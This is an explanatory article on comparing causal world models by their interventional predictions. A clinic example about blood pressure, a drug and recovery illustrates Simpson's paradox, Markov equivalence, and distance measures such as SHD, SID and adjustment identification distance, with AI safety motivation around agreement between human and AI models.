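# Comparing world models by what they predict about interventions

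## Why two models can predict alike and disagree about actions

A world model is whatever in an agent, such as a person, a robot or a language model, determines how it expects the world to behave, including in response to actions. A doctor can correctly predict which patients will recover but be wrong about what a drug would do to them. Measures of how much two world models differ come from causal discovery, which infers causes and effects from data, and from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards how to act. These measures matter for AI safety because a person who lets an AI system choose actions depends on the system's expectations about what each action would do.

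AI researchers have not settled what counts as a world model. *A Step Toward World Models* (2025), a survey of robotic manipulation, reports that some groups expect a world model to generate video, while others expect it to predict more abstract internal states. Both aim to capture how an environment changes and how actions affect it. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) defines a world model by its function, which is to predict how the relevant parts of the environment may evolve, given a history and, optionally, a candidate sequence of actions. Because the actions are optional, a model can meet this definition without predicting the result of any action. The same survey cautions that realistic-looking video does not show that a model captures the effects of a robot's movements.

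### Causal graphs, structural equations and interventions

A causal graph is a directed acyclic graph (DAG) whose arrows run from direct causes to their effects and never form a cycle. The direct causes of a variable are its parents. A structural causal model adds one equation per variable, which computes the variable's value from its parents and a noise term. Peyrard and West, in *A Ladder of Causal Distances*, write the equation as Xᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Nᵢ), where PAᵢ stands for the parents and Nᵢ for the noise, meaning ignored influences and randomness. The sign := means that the right-hand side determines the left, and that changing the left does not affect the right.

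If the noise terms are independent of one another, the probability of any full set of values is a product with one factor per variable:

P(v₁, …, vₙ) = P(v₁ | pa₁) × … × P(vₙ | paₙ)

This is the observational distribution, the probabilities of what an onlooker sees when nobody intervenes. An intervention, written do(X=x), sets the variable X to the value x from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes. It replaces the equation for X with the constant x, leaves the other equations unchanged, and removes the arrows into X from the graph. It also removes the factor for X from the product and sets X to x in the remaining factors. The shortened product, called the truncated factorisation, gives the interventional distribution, the probabilities of outcomes after the intervention. All its factors are observational, so anyone who has the right graph, with no hidden common causes, can compute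 the effect of an action from observational data alone.

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who introduced the do-notation, sorts causal questions into three levels: seeing (what does a symptom tell us about a disease?), doing (if I take an aspirin, will my headache go?) and imagining otherwise (was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?). *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes an invented population in which one drug looks very different at each level. Doctors prescribe it mainly to patients with high blood pressure, a symptom that only people with a natural resistance to the disease develop. Among patients who take the drug, 74 per cent survive, against 32 per cent of those who don't. Yet only 25 per cent would survive if everyone were given the drug, compared with 40 per cent if nobody were. This is because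 the drug helps resistant patients and harms the rest, and doctors give it mostly to the resistant. Of the patients who died without the drug, only about 2 per cent would have survived had they taken it.

### The clinic example

A smaller example shows how two models can make all the same observational predictions and still disagree about actions. A clinic records whether each patient has high (Z=1) or normal (Z=0) blood pressure, takes a drug (X=1) or not (X=0), and recovers (Y=1) or not (Y=0).

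Model H is the human's model. In its graph, blood pressure (Z) influences who takes the drug (X) and who recovers (Y), and the drug also influences recovery. Half the patients have high blood pressure, and 80 per cent of them take the drug, compared with 20 per cent of patients with normal pressure. The table gives the chance of recovery in each group for Model H and two rivals, A and B.

| Blood pressure | Drug | Share of patients | Recovery in H and A | Recovery in B |
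|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (Z=0) | No (X=0) | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Normal (Z=0) | Yes (X=1) | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| High (Z=1) | No (X=0) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| High (Z=1) | Yes (X=1) | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.66 |

One set of structural equations that produces H's numbers uses three independent noise terms, each uniform between 0 and 1:

- Z = 1 if U_Z < 0.5
- X = 1 if U_X < 0.2 + 0.6Z
- Y = 1 if U_Y < 0.8 + 0.1X − 0.6Z

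To find out what the drug does according to H, delete the second equation and fix X. Blood pressure keeps its usual distribution, half high and half normal, because in H nothing flows from the drug back to blood pressure:

- P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60
- P(Y=1 | do(X=0)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50

A doctor who relies on H prescribes the drug.

Answering questions at the third level requires the equations themselves, as *3 layer causal hierarchy* points out. Suppose a patient with high blood pressure took the drug and recovered. By the equations above, U_Y was below 0.3, and the patient would have recovered without the drug only if it was below 0.2, so the chance that they would have recovered anyway is two thirds. If recovery with the drug and recovery without it instead depend on two independent noise terms, that chance falls to 0.2, although every number in the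 table and every interventional prediction stays the same. Deciding whether to prescribe the drug requires only those interventional predictions, which are at the second level.

Model A has the same joint distribution as H, down to the last decimal, but its first arrow runs the other way: the drug causes the blood pressure. Bayes' rule supplies the new factors. Half the patients take the drug; 80 per cent of those have high blood pressure, against 20 per cent of the rest. In A the drug has no parents, so do(X=1) removes no arrows, and blood pressure responds to the treatment:

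- P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42
- P(Y=1 | do(X=0)) = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

A doctor who relies on A withholds the drug. The figures 0.42 and 0.68 are also the raw recovery rates in the clinic's files, where 210 of the 500 patients who took the drug recovered, as did 340 of the 500 who did not. Both models reproduce those rates. In H, the rate is lower among patients who took the drug because sicker people take it, whereas in A it is lower because the drug raises blood pressure, and the harm from that outweighs the drug's benefits.

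This pattern, in which an association reverses once the data are split into groups, is called Simpson's paradox. Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, uses almost the same pair of graphs, with gender as a common cause of treatment and recovery in one and blood pressure as an effect of treatment in the other. The split figures are the right ones to use when the third variable is a common cause, and the combined figures are right when the treatment affects it, as in his blood-pressure graph. He explains that the reversal shocks people because an action that raises the chance of recovery in every subgroup must raise it overall, *provided that* the action doesn't change the sizes of the subgroups. In H the drug meets that condition. In A it moves patients from the normal group into the high-pressure group, which is how it can raise recovery by ten points in both groups and still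 lower it by 26 points overall.

Model B has the same graph as H and the same probabilities for blood pressure and drug-taking. It differs only in its recovery rates, which are badly off. Under intervention, it predicts a recovery rate of 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.66 = 0.82 with the drug and 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.30 without it.

| | Model H | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery among patients seen to take the drug | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.72 |
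| Recovery among patients seen not to take it | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Recovery under do(X=1) | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.82 |
| Recovery under do(X=0) | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Better choice | Drug | No drug | Drug |
| Observational KL divergence from H, in nats | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

The last row gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard score for predictive error. It is the log ratio of two distributions' probabilities, averaged under the first distribution, and its unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural. For B, the four groups contribute 0.4 × 0.193 + 0.1 × 0.084 + 0.1 × 0.044 + 0.4 × 0.269, or about 0.20.

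### Why more records cannot separate H from A

Two causal graphs are Markov equivalent when they imply the same conditional independences, statements of the form "someone who already knows b learns nothing more about c from a". Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, showed that two graphs are equivalent if and only if they link the same pairs of variables, ignoring arrow direction, and have the same *uncoupled head-to-head nodes*, which are variables with arrows from two causes that are not linked to each other. The chain a → b → c, its reverse, and the fork a ← b → c are all equivalent, since P(a)P(b|a) and P(b)P(a|b) are two ways of writing P(a,b). The graph a → b ← c is not equivalent to them, because it makes a and c independent. When Verma and Pearl say that no experiment could distinguish equivalent models, they mean experiments that only collect observations.

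H and A pass because each links all three pairs of variables, so neither contains two unlinked causes or implies an independence that the records could contradict. O'Donnell, Korb and Allison (2021) note in *Causal KL* that a fully connected graph can fit any distribution, given the right parameters. Three variables have six possible orderings and hence six fully connected graphs, all of which reproduce the clinic's records exactly. In H, the drug raises recovery from 0.50 to 0.60. In the two graphs that put the drug first, it lowers recovery from 0.68 to 0.42. In the other three, recovery comes before the drug, so the drug has no effect and 55 per cent recover with or without it. A doctor would immediately reject these last three for reasons that are not in the table.

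More patient records do not help distinguish H from A. They improve the estimate of the joint distribution, but H and A have the same joint distribution, so they assign the same likelihood to every possible set of records, however large. The definitions in *A Local Method for Identifying Causal Relations under Markov Equivalence* (2021) imply that observational data can determine an arrow's direction only if it is the same throughout the equivalence class, the set of all graphs equivalent to the true one. No arrow in the clinic example meets this condition.

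The clinic example is not unusual. Bareinboim and colleagues show that for any structural causal model, there is another with the same observational distribution but different interventional ones. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) also shows, in a more abstract setting, that without assumptions the observational distribution never determines all the interventional ones. Researchers get around this by making assumptions about the graph, so their conclusions depend partly on those assumptions.

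Knowing the correct causal arrows may not be enough to predict the effect of an action if a common cause is unrecorded. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) describes a clinic where doctors give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of patients, who do not recover on either treatment, and treatment 1 to everyone else. The records omit age. For one value of the example's free parameter, the recorded recovery rates are 0 for treatment 0 and 0.25 for treatment 1, but giving everyone treatment 0 would cure 40 per cent and giving everyone treatment 1 only 20 per cent. An analyst who knew that treatment affects recovery and that something unrecorded affects both still could not work out the treatment's effect from the records. Bareinboim and colleagues construct two models with that same graph and identical records, but the chance of a good outcome under do(X=1) is 5/8 in one and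 1/4 in the other.

Models that fit the same observations can also disagree about situations that never arise unless somebody intervenes. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower bound on the error this causes. The bound depends on the two models that disagree on the largest share of the permitted interventions, among all those that fit the observations perfectly. Whatever method a learner uses to pick a model from observations, its expected error is at least half that share for some possible truth. If the two models differ about situations that passive observation never reaches, the bound does not shrink towards zero as data accumulate. The clinic example illustrates the reasoning, although the problem there is the direction of an arrow. The files look the same whether H or A is true, so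 any rule for choosing between them, including a coin flip, must be wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds.

The dispute between H and A can still be tested. O'Donnell and colleagues stress that having no *observational* evidence is different from having no evidence. They cite the statistician Ronald Fisher's point that a gene might cause both smoking and lung cancer. Records of smoking and cancer alone cannot exclude that, but an intervention on smoking could. For H and A, the intervention could be a randomised trial of the drug. If H is right, about 60 per cent of patients assigned the drug will recover and half of them will have high blood pressure. If A is right, 42 per cent will recover and 80 per cent will have high blood pressure.

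Background knowledge can also decide between the models. If the nurse measures blood pressure before anyone takes the drug, A is ruled out. But timing is not always a reliable guide. In one of Pearl's graphs, hidden variables link Z to both treatment and recovery, and the combined figures are correct even if Z comes before the treatment.

### Accurate forecasts and wrong decisions

A predicts the clinic's records exactly as H does, and B predicts them poorly. Yet a doctor who wanted a substitute model that leads to the same decisions as H would do better with B. Any score based only on forecasts of the clinic's records ranks the two models in the wrong order for this purpose. Refining the score would not help, because A's forecasts already match H's exactly. Peyrard and West make the general point that goodness of fit operates only on the first level, seeing.

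B has a real advantage, but it could disappear if the stakes changed. B estimates the drug's benefit at 52 percentage points, compared with 10 under H. If the drug had side effects as bad as losing 20 percentage points of recovery, a doctor using H would stop prescribing it and a doctor using B would continue. B and H lead to the same choice for this decision at these stakes, but that is little evidence that they would do so for another decision.

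The same gap appears in work on AI agents. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026), which studies agents driven by language models, distinguishes predicting what follows an action from predicting the action's causal effect. In the clinic example, under model H, recovery follows the drug in 42 per cent of cases, but the drug's effect is to bring recovery to 60 per cent. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making* (2026) traces the problem to the policy behind the training data, where a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. A model can learn what tends to happen under that policy and still be wrong about the alternatives. The clinic's policy is to give the drug mostly to patients with high blood pressure. While that policy stays in force, the forecasts from H and A are equally accurate. They diverge only when somebody changes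 the policy, which is when a forecast of the consequences is most useful. Current systems show signs of the same gap. In *CivWorldBench* (2026), a test of language models in simulated multi-agent worlds, models' rankings on forecasting do not reliably match their rankings on predicting interventions.

*Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) draws on the philosopher James Woodward, who calls a model invariant under an intervention when it correctly predicts the real-world outcome of that intervention. Woodward adds that a generalisation may be invariant under some interventions and not others, so we shouldn't classify models as simply causal or not causal. H and A also illustrate this, since both predict the recovery rates in the table if someone sets *both* the drug and the blood pressure from outside, but they disagree if someone sets the drug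 alone.

### Agreement where it matters

The practical question is whether we could use a measure to certify that an AI system and a person agree wherever someone has to make an important decision. The person's model would serve as the standard, or reference model, as H does in the clinic. Candidate measures include structural Hamming distance, structural intervention distance, distances between interventional distributions, interventional KL divergence and comparisons of the decisions each model recommends.

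There is some reason to think that a capable AI system has a causal model to compare. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves that any agent able to solve a decision task robustly must have learned a causal model of the process that generates its data, whatever its training or architecture. But neither the system nor the person comes with a labelled graph, so an evaluator has to recover both models first. The variables also have to match. The clinic's three models share Z, X and Y by construction, whereas an AI system may track something that only roughly corresponds to "high blood pressure". The evaluator also has to choose the interventions, and the choice matters because A would match H perfectly in a test that always set drug and blood pressure together.

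The essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* suggests that two people with very different beliefs may have world models that differ in only one or a few small places, which a handful of do() operations would bring into line. Even a difference that small can reverse the treatment of every patient, as the single reversed arrow between H and A does.

Limited certificates already exist. The procedure of Khanzadeh and colleagues starts with a set of candidate models that all fit the observations. It repeatedly performs an intervention on which the candidates disagree and discards those that predicted the wrong outcome, until the remaining models agree on every permitted intervention below a chosen cost. If the true system was among the original candidates, the remaining models also agree with it on all those interventions, including the ones never performed. In the group's audit of image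 classifiers, some networks bypassed an internal unit that every candidate relied on. Certificates covering interventions on that unit could then be invalid without the procedure detecting it, and twenty extra random interventions refuted 69 per cent of them.

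## Comparing causal graphs: structural Hamming distance and structural intervention distance

The causal graphs of Models H and A differ only in the direction of the arrow between blood pressure and the drug, yet they lead to opposite treatment decisions. Causal discovery researchers have two main ways to score such a difference using only the graphs. Structural Hamming distance (SHD) counts the pairs of variables whose edges differ. Structural intervention distance (SID) counts the cause–outcome pairs for which one graph gives a wrong formula for computing the effect, assuming the other graph is correct.

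### Structural Hamming distance

SHD counts the pairs of variables on which two graphs differ, either because only one graph has an arrow between them or because the arrows point in opposite directions. With p variables, the highest possible score is p(p−1)/2, the number of pairs. H and A both have arrows from blood pressure to recovery and from the drug to recovery but differ on the remaining pair, so their SHD is 1 out of 3. Model B has the same graph as H and scores 0. *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs* (Peters and Bühlmann, 2013) traces the measure to a 2003 paper by Acid and de Campos. SHD remains the most popular distance between causal graphs, largely because it is quick to compute and easy to understand.

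Researchers disagree about whether to count a reversed arrow as one mistake or as two, a missing arrow plus an extra one. Taeb, Guo and Henckel (2025) describe both versions in *Model-oriented graph distances via partially ordered sets*. The double count puts A at a distance of 2 from H. Discovery algorithms also produce undirected edges when the data don't determine an arrow's direction. Both versions add 1 when one graph has an undirected edge where the other has an arrow, so only the double count treats an undetermined direction as a smaller mistake than a wrong one. Some researchers instead convert each graph to a pattern that represents its whole equivalence class and compare the patterns, which gives H and A a distance of 0. This is fair to an algorithm that has only observational data, but it doesn't help a doctor choose a treatment.

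SHD does not measure how strong an influence is. Suppose the clinic's doctors had given the drug to 51 per cent of patients with high blood pressure and 49 per cent of the rest, instead of 80 and 20. Blood pressure and the drug would then be almost unrelated, and reversing the arrow between them would barely change the predicted recovery rates. A would predict 0.594 with the drug and 0.506 without it, compared with 0.60 and 0.50 in H. The drug would be the better choice under both models, but the SHD would still be 1.

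SHD also ignores where in the graph a mistake occurs. Peters and Bühlmann give an example with five variables, in which X₁ causes X₂ and both of them cause Y₁, Y₂ and Y₃. A graph that adds an arrow from Y₁ to Y₂ has an SHD of 1 from the true graph, as does a graph that reverses the arrow between X₁ and X₂. An analyst using the graph with the extra arrow would still correctly compute all 20 possible effects of one variable on another, but the reversed arrow would make eight of them wrong.

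### Structural intervention distance, step by step

SID counts those wrong effects. It assumes that an analyst has observational records and uses a causal graph to decide how to compute effects from them. The standard method is adjustment, which splits the records into groups, finds the outcome's frequency in each group among cases where the cause had the chosen value, and averages over the groups:

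P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z), summed over the values of z

The variables z that define the groups are called the adjustment set. The set is valid if the formula gives the correct interventional distribution. Adjusting for blood pressure in the clinic's records gives a recovery rate of 0.60 with the drug, which is correct if H is true. Adjusting for nothing gives the raw rate, 0.42.

In the true graph, the parents of a variable always form a valid adjustment set for its effect on any variable that is not itself one of those parents. If the outcome is one of the parents, no calculation is necessary, because acting on an effect does not change its cause. SID applies this recipe to the compared graph and checks the result against the reference graph:

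1. Choose an ordered pair of variables, one to intervene on and one as the outcome.
2. Look up the parents of the intervened variable in the compared graph.
3. If the outcome is one of those parents, the compared graph implies that the intervention has no effect on it. Count an error if the reference graph has a directed path from the intervened variable to the outcome.
4. If the outcome is not one of those parents, check whether they form a valid adjustment set in the reference graph. Count an error if they do not.
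5. Repeat for all p(p−1) ordered pairs and add up the errors.

The check in step 4 needs no data. A valid set must exclude every variable on a directed path from the cause to the outcome, and everything downstream of those variables, because controlling for them would remove or distort part of the effect. It must also block every other path between the cause and the outcome, so that common causes do not contribute to the association.

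The clinic example has three variables, and so six ordered pairs. The table compares graph A with the reference, H. Its last two columns give the probability that the outcome equals 1 when someone sets the first variable to 1.

| Intervene on | Outcome | Recipe from A's graph | Correct by H's graph? | A | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | Blood pressure | Adjust for nothing | No | 0.80 | 0.50 |
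| Drug | Recovery | Adjust for nothing | No | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Blood pressure | Drug | No effect | No | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Blood pressure | Recovery | Adjust for the drug | No | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Recovery | Drug | No effect | Yes | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Recovery | Blood pressure | No effect | Yes | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The SID is therefore 4 out of 6. In A, the drug has no parents, so an analyst using A would estimate the drug's effects from the raw frequencies, without adjusting for the common cause in H. Blood pressure is also an effect of the drug in A, which implies that changing a patient's blood pressure would not change the chance of getting the drug. In the fourth row, A's recipe adjusts for the drug as if it were a common cause of blood pressure and recovery. In H, blood pressure affects recovery partly through the drug, because doctors prescribe it in response to blood pressure, and adjusting for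 the drug leaves out that part of the effect. The resulting error is only three percentage points, but it counts as much toward the SID as the error that reverses the treatment decision.

B has an SID of 0 because its graph is identical to H's and so gives all the same recipes.

An error in this count means that the recipe fails for at least one distribution compatible with the reference graph, but not necessarily for the distribution in the analyst's records. Peters and Bühlmann chose this definition because any wrong graph can still give correct predictions under some distribution. For example, if all the variables were independent, every graph would correctly predict that no intervention has any effect.

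### What a low or zero score means

A's SID of 4 is the highest that a single wrong edge can cause with three variables. Changing one edge alters the parents of at most two variables, and each has p−1 possible outcomes, so a graph with an SHD of 1 has an SID of at most 2(p−1). The reversed arrow in the five-variable example also reaches this limit, which is 8.

A low SID does not limit SHD. SID is 0 whenever the compared graph contains every arrow of the reference graph, however many it adds. If the reference graph has no arrows and the compared graph links every pair of variables, SHD is at its maximum but SID is 0. Extra arrows only make the analyst adjust for more variables than necessary, which still gives the right answer when there are enough records to make estimates within the finer groups. Peters and Bühlmann suggest also reporting the difference in the number of arrows. The two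 graphs are identical if and only if that difference and the SID are both 0.

This makes SID a lenient test of whether two parties model the world the same way. Suppose a person believes that a drug affects only recovery, and an AI system's graph contains all the person's arrows plus several from the drug to side effects. With the person's graph as the reference, the SID is 0, although the two disagree about what the drug might do.

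SID also depends on which graph is the reference. Let graph C be H without the arrow between blood pressure and the drug. C scores 2 when H is the reference, because an analyst using C would not adjust for blood pressure when computing the drug's effects on recovery and on blood pressure itself. H scores 0 when C is the reference, because H contains all of C's arrows. When neither graph is an estimate of the other, Peters and Bühlmann recommend averaging the two scores, which gives 1 here. The clinic's main comparison happens to be symmetric, since H also scores 4 when A is the reference.

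### Distances based on partially ordered sets

Taeb and colleagues object that SID is not a true distance. It is asymmetric, it can give different graphs a score of 0, and it violates the triangle inequality, the rule that the direct route is never longer than a detour. The clinic example shows this violation. With H as the reference, C scores 2, and with C as the reference, A scores 0 because A also contains C's two arrows. Under the triangle inequality, A could then score at most 2 with H as the reference, but it scores 4. The averaged version also violates the rule, because H to C and C to A score 1 each while H to A scores 4.

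The triangle inequality lets us combine comparisons. If a measure obeys it, and an AI system's model is within 3 of a doctor's while the doctor's is within 2 of the truth, then the system's model is within 5 of the truth. SID does not obey the triangle inequality, so its scores cannot be combined this way.

Taeb and colleagues propose an alternative based on the set of causal systems that each graph permits. A missing arrow rules out a direct influence, while an arrow allows one without requiring it, so adding an arrow enlarges the set. Containment gives these sets a partial order, since two sets can overlap without either containing the other. Two graphs are neighbours if one's set contains the other's and no third graph's set lies strictly between them. The distance between any two graphs is the smallest number of steps between neighbours needed to get from one to the other.

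For causal DAGs, a step means adding or removing one arrow. The shortest route from H to A takes two steps. The first removes the arrow between blood pressure and the drug, which gives graph C, and the second adds the opposite arrow. In general, the new distance between DAGs equals the version of SHD that counts a reversal twice, which Taeb and colleagues take as a reason to prefer the double count. Like SHD, the new distance doesn't account for where in the graph an error occurs, since reversing any other single arrow also takes two steps.

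The new distance differs from SHD when the graphs represent equivalence classes. In one example with eleven variables, each of four graphs permits fewer distributions than the one before it. The new distances from the first graph to the second, third and fourth are 1, 2 and 6. The single-count SHDs are 11, 2 and 6, which make the second graph the farthest when it should be the nearest. This happens because removing one edge gives a direction to many others, and SHD counts each of those changes. When Taeb and colleagues simulated data from the first graph and fitted all four, the second, third and fourth scored worse than the first by about 690, 1,084 and 10,159 points on a standard measure of goodness of fit, which matches the order of the new distances. The new distance is hard to compute, and their program for equivalence classes handles at most about 13 variables.

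### When the data leave the graph undecided

Many discovery algorithms return an equivalence class of graphs, so there may not be a single SID score. Peters and Bühlmann report the lowest and highest scores among the graphs in the class. For a chain of causes X₁ → … → Xₚ, these scores span the full possible range because the class includes both the true chain, which scores 0, and the fully reversed chain, which gets every pair wrong and scores p(p−1).

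The clinic's class consists of the six fully connected graphs and is just as uninformative. In the table, each variable causes every variable listed after it, and H is the reference.

| Causal order | SHD | SID |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure, drug, recovery (H) | 0 | 0 |
| Blood pressure, recovery, drug | 1 | 2 |
| Drug, blood pressure, recovery (A) | 1 | 4 |
| Drug, recovery, blood pressure | 2 | 5 |
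| Recovery, blood pressure, drug | 2 | 5 |
| Recovery, drug, blood pressure | 3 | 6 |

An algorithm that correctly identified the class would get an SID between 0 and 6 out of 6. The second row also shows that the total does not measure practical harm. That graph has half the SID of A, but it wrongly implies that the drug has no effect on recovery, the one effect the doctor needs to know.

If the reference is itself an equivalence class, Peters and Bühlmann count only the effects that the class determines. The clinic's class determines none, so every possible graph scores 0 against it, and a person who said they knew none of the directions would appear to agree with everyone.

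### How the two measures behave in simulations

Peters and Bühlmann drew 10,000 pairs of random graphs with five variables and many edges, and 10,000 with 20 variables and few edges. SHD and SID often disagreed, and pairs with an SHD of only 1 or 2 had widely varying SIDs. For each pair, Peters and Bühlmann also generated a system of linear equations that followed the reference graph, with random coefficients and normally distributed noise. They used each graph to calculate how much every variable would change per unit change in every other, and counted the pairs of variables for which the two results differed. The count equalled the SID for all 20,000 pairs of graphs.

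The definition does not guarantee this match, since it requires only that each error appear under *some* compatible distribution. The result suggests that the errors appear under almost any compatible distribution, at least for linear systems. But the simulation counted two effects as different if they were more than 0.00000001 apart, so it shows that SID counts errors correctly but not that the errors are large.

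The choice of measure can also change which discovery method looks best. In another experiment, Peters and Bühlmann ran several algorithms on data generated from 100 random graphs. The PC algorithm and its conservative variant use statistical tests to remove edges between conditionally independent variables, then orient as many of the remaining edges as they can. Two greedy methods search for the graph that fits best, and one of them assumes, correctly in this experiment, that the noise terms have the same variance. The table gives average scores for 40 variables and 100 data points, with the lowest and highest SID for methods that return an equivalence class.

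| Method | SHD | SID |
|---|---|---|
| PC | 22.6 | 91.3 to 124.2 |
| Conservative PC | 27.2 | 56.7 to 147.5 |
| Greedy search over equivalence classes | 45.4 | 58.9 to 65.9 |
| Greedy search assuming equal noise | 43.7 | 37.2 |
| Random graph | 377.9 | 119.1 |

Here, SHD is a poor guide for choosing an algorithm to predict interventions. PC has the best SHD of the four algorithms but the worst SID when each is scored by the lowest SID in the class. When they are scored by the highest SID, conservative PC does even worse than PC. The greedy search that assumes equal noise has almost twice PC's SHD but gets the fewest effects wrong. Peters and Bühlmann explain that PC finds which variables are linked more reliably than it finds the directions of the links.

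### Is the score better than a guess?

PC's highest SID in that table is slightly worse than a random graph's average SID. With five variables and 100 data points, the random graph had a lower SID than PC's highest in 77 of 100 runs, but a lower SHD than PC in only 8.

The random graphs were a weak baseline for SHD. They contained about half of all possible edges, or roughly 390, whereas the true graphs with 40 variables averaged 30. Most of the random graphs' SHD of 378 therefore came from extra edges. An empty graph, which requires no data, would have scored about 30, better than both greedy methods.

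*Are You Doing Better Than Random Guessing?* (Petersen, 2024) proposes a fairer baseline, called a negative control after the untreated group in an experiment. Its opening example compares a true graph with five variables and eight edges to a randomly drawn estimate with seven edges. Six of the seven estimated links are real, a precision of 0.86, and the estimate finds six of the eight real links, a recall of 0.75. Established algorithms get similar scores on simulated data. Among 1,000 random graphs with seven edges, the median precision and recall were also 0.86 and 0.75.

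This happens because eight of the ten possible links are in the true graph. If a guesser places links at random, the number of correct ones follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement. Expected precision equals the share of possible links that are in the true graph, here 0.8, and expected recall equals the share of possible links that the guesser placed, here 0.7. Adding more random links therefore raises expected recall without lowering expected precision.

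Petersen also uses this distribution to test whether two graphs share more links than chance would produce. In one example, two experts drew a causal graph of depression and heart disease with 22 variables, and an algorithm produced another from data on 3,145 Danish men. Each graph had 30 links out of a possible 231, and they shared ten. About four shared links would be expected by chance, and the probability of ten or more is 0.002. The graphs therefore passed the test even though two thirds of each graph's links were missing from the other.

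The test covers only which variables are linked. When directions matter, the arrows in a random graph are not independent, because they must not form a cycle, so Petersen uses simulation instead. For every estimated graph, the evaluator draws a random graph with a similar number of edges, scores it with the same measure, and reports how often the random graph does at least as well. *Nonasymptotic causal structure learning in generalized linear DAGs with continuous optimization* (2026) uses this method to evaluate a new algorithm by SHD, with random graphs that have exactly as many edges as the estimated graph. The algorithm scores clearly better than the random graphs.

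The clinic example is small enough to do this by hand. The six graphs in the earlier table are all the possible graphs with three edges, and they average an SHD of 1.5 and an SID of 3.7. A's SHD of 1 is better than a random guess, while its SID of 4 is slightly worse.

A different baseline keeps the graph's shape and shuffles the variables' names. *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test* counts the inconsistencies between a graph and observed data, then tests whether the shuffled versions have significantly more. The test needs no reference graph, so it can be used when the true graph is unknown. But it could not distinguish H from A, because every shuffled version of a fully connected graph fits the clinic's records perfectly.

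### Other ways of using a graph

SID assumes that an analyst always adjusts for the parents of the cause. *Adjustment Identification Distance* (Henckel, Würtzen and Weichwald, 2024) generalises SID by allowing other identification strategies, which are procedures for deriving a formula for an effect from a graph. Each distance combines a strategy with a verifier, which checks whether each formula is correct in the reference graph, and counts the incorrect formulas. The count represents how often an idealised practitioner using that strategy would be wrong.

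They develop three strategies:

- *Parent adjustment* uses the parents of the cause. Between DAGs, the resulting distance is the same as SID.
- *Ancestor adjustment* uses everything upstream of the cause. It suits a practitioner who trusts the graph's causal order more than its individual arrows.
- *Optimal adjustment* uses the valid set that gives the most precise estimates for a large class of statistical methods. Roughly, it consists of the other parents of the variables on the causal path from cause to outcome.

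These distances can differ greatly. Suppose the true graph links every pair of p variables in a fixed order, and the compared graph keeps only the chain from each variable to the next. Both graphs have the same causal order, so the ancestor distance is 0. The parent distance is (p−2)², which for ten variables is 64 errors out of 90. Henckel and colleagues also removed one arrow from each of 300 random graphs with 30 variables. On average, this caused 11.2 errors under parent adjustment, 5.9 under optimal adjustment and 2.0 under ancestor adjustment. The parent and ancestor scores were almost uncorrelated (0.09), so one cannot replace the other.

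All three strategies give A a score of 4 against H. They differ on a doctor who draws H's graph without the arrow from the drug to recovery because she thinks the drug does nothing. Under parent adjustment, the calculation of the drug's effect in her graph still adjusts for blood pressure. Applied to the clinic's records, this gives the correct recovery rate of 0.60, so the parent strategy finds no error in the drug's effect on recovery. Her SID is 1, but the error concerns the effect of recovery on the drug. The ancestor and optimal strategies first check whether recovery is downstream of the drug. In her graph it is not, so they return the overall recovery rate of 0.55, which is wrong. These two strategies are better for comparing what two parties *believe* about a drug, as opposed to how well they would analyse data about it.

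The example considers only one cause and one outcome. By default, the distance covers all ordered pairs of variables, but an evaluator can restrict it to chosen treatments and outcomes. For the drug's effect on recovery alone, the score against H is 1 out of 1 for A and 0 for B. This restriction lets an evaluator who cares about a few important decisions ignore errors such as A's claim about how blood pressure affects prescribing. The evaluator still has to choose the pairs, and the count weights them equally, regardless of the stakes.

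Equivalence classes also get a single score instead of a range. If a graph does not determine an effect, the strategy returns no formula, and the verifier checks whether the effect is also undetermined in the reference graph. Henckel and colleagues argue that a sensible practitioner would respond to an undetermined effect by seeking a better graph, not by picking a direction at random. The result can look harsh when the reference is a fully directed graph, because leaving an effect undetermined then counts as an error, just as a wrong formula does. The clinic's correct equivalence class leaves all six effects undetermined while H determines them all, so the class scores 6 errors out of 6, worse than A. Converting H to its equivalence class before the comparison brings the score to 0.

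The newer distances are also much faster to compute. The original SID program's running time grows roughly with the fourth power of the number of variables, and exponentially for equivalence classes. The running time for the parent and ancestor distances grows with the square of the number of variables for graphs with few edges, and with the cube for graphs with many. This table gives the largest graphs that Henckel and colleagues could compare within a minute on a laptop.

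| Distance | Variables, few edges | Variables, many edges |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | 13,601 | 962 |
| Ancestor | 8,211 | 932 |
| Optimal set | 1,105 | 508 |
| Original SID program | 256 | 239 |

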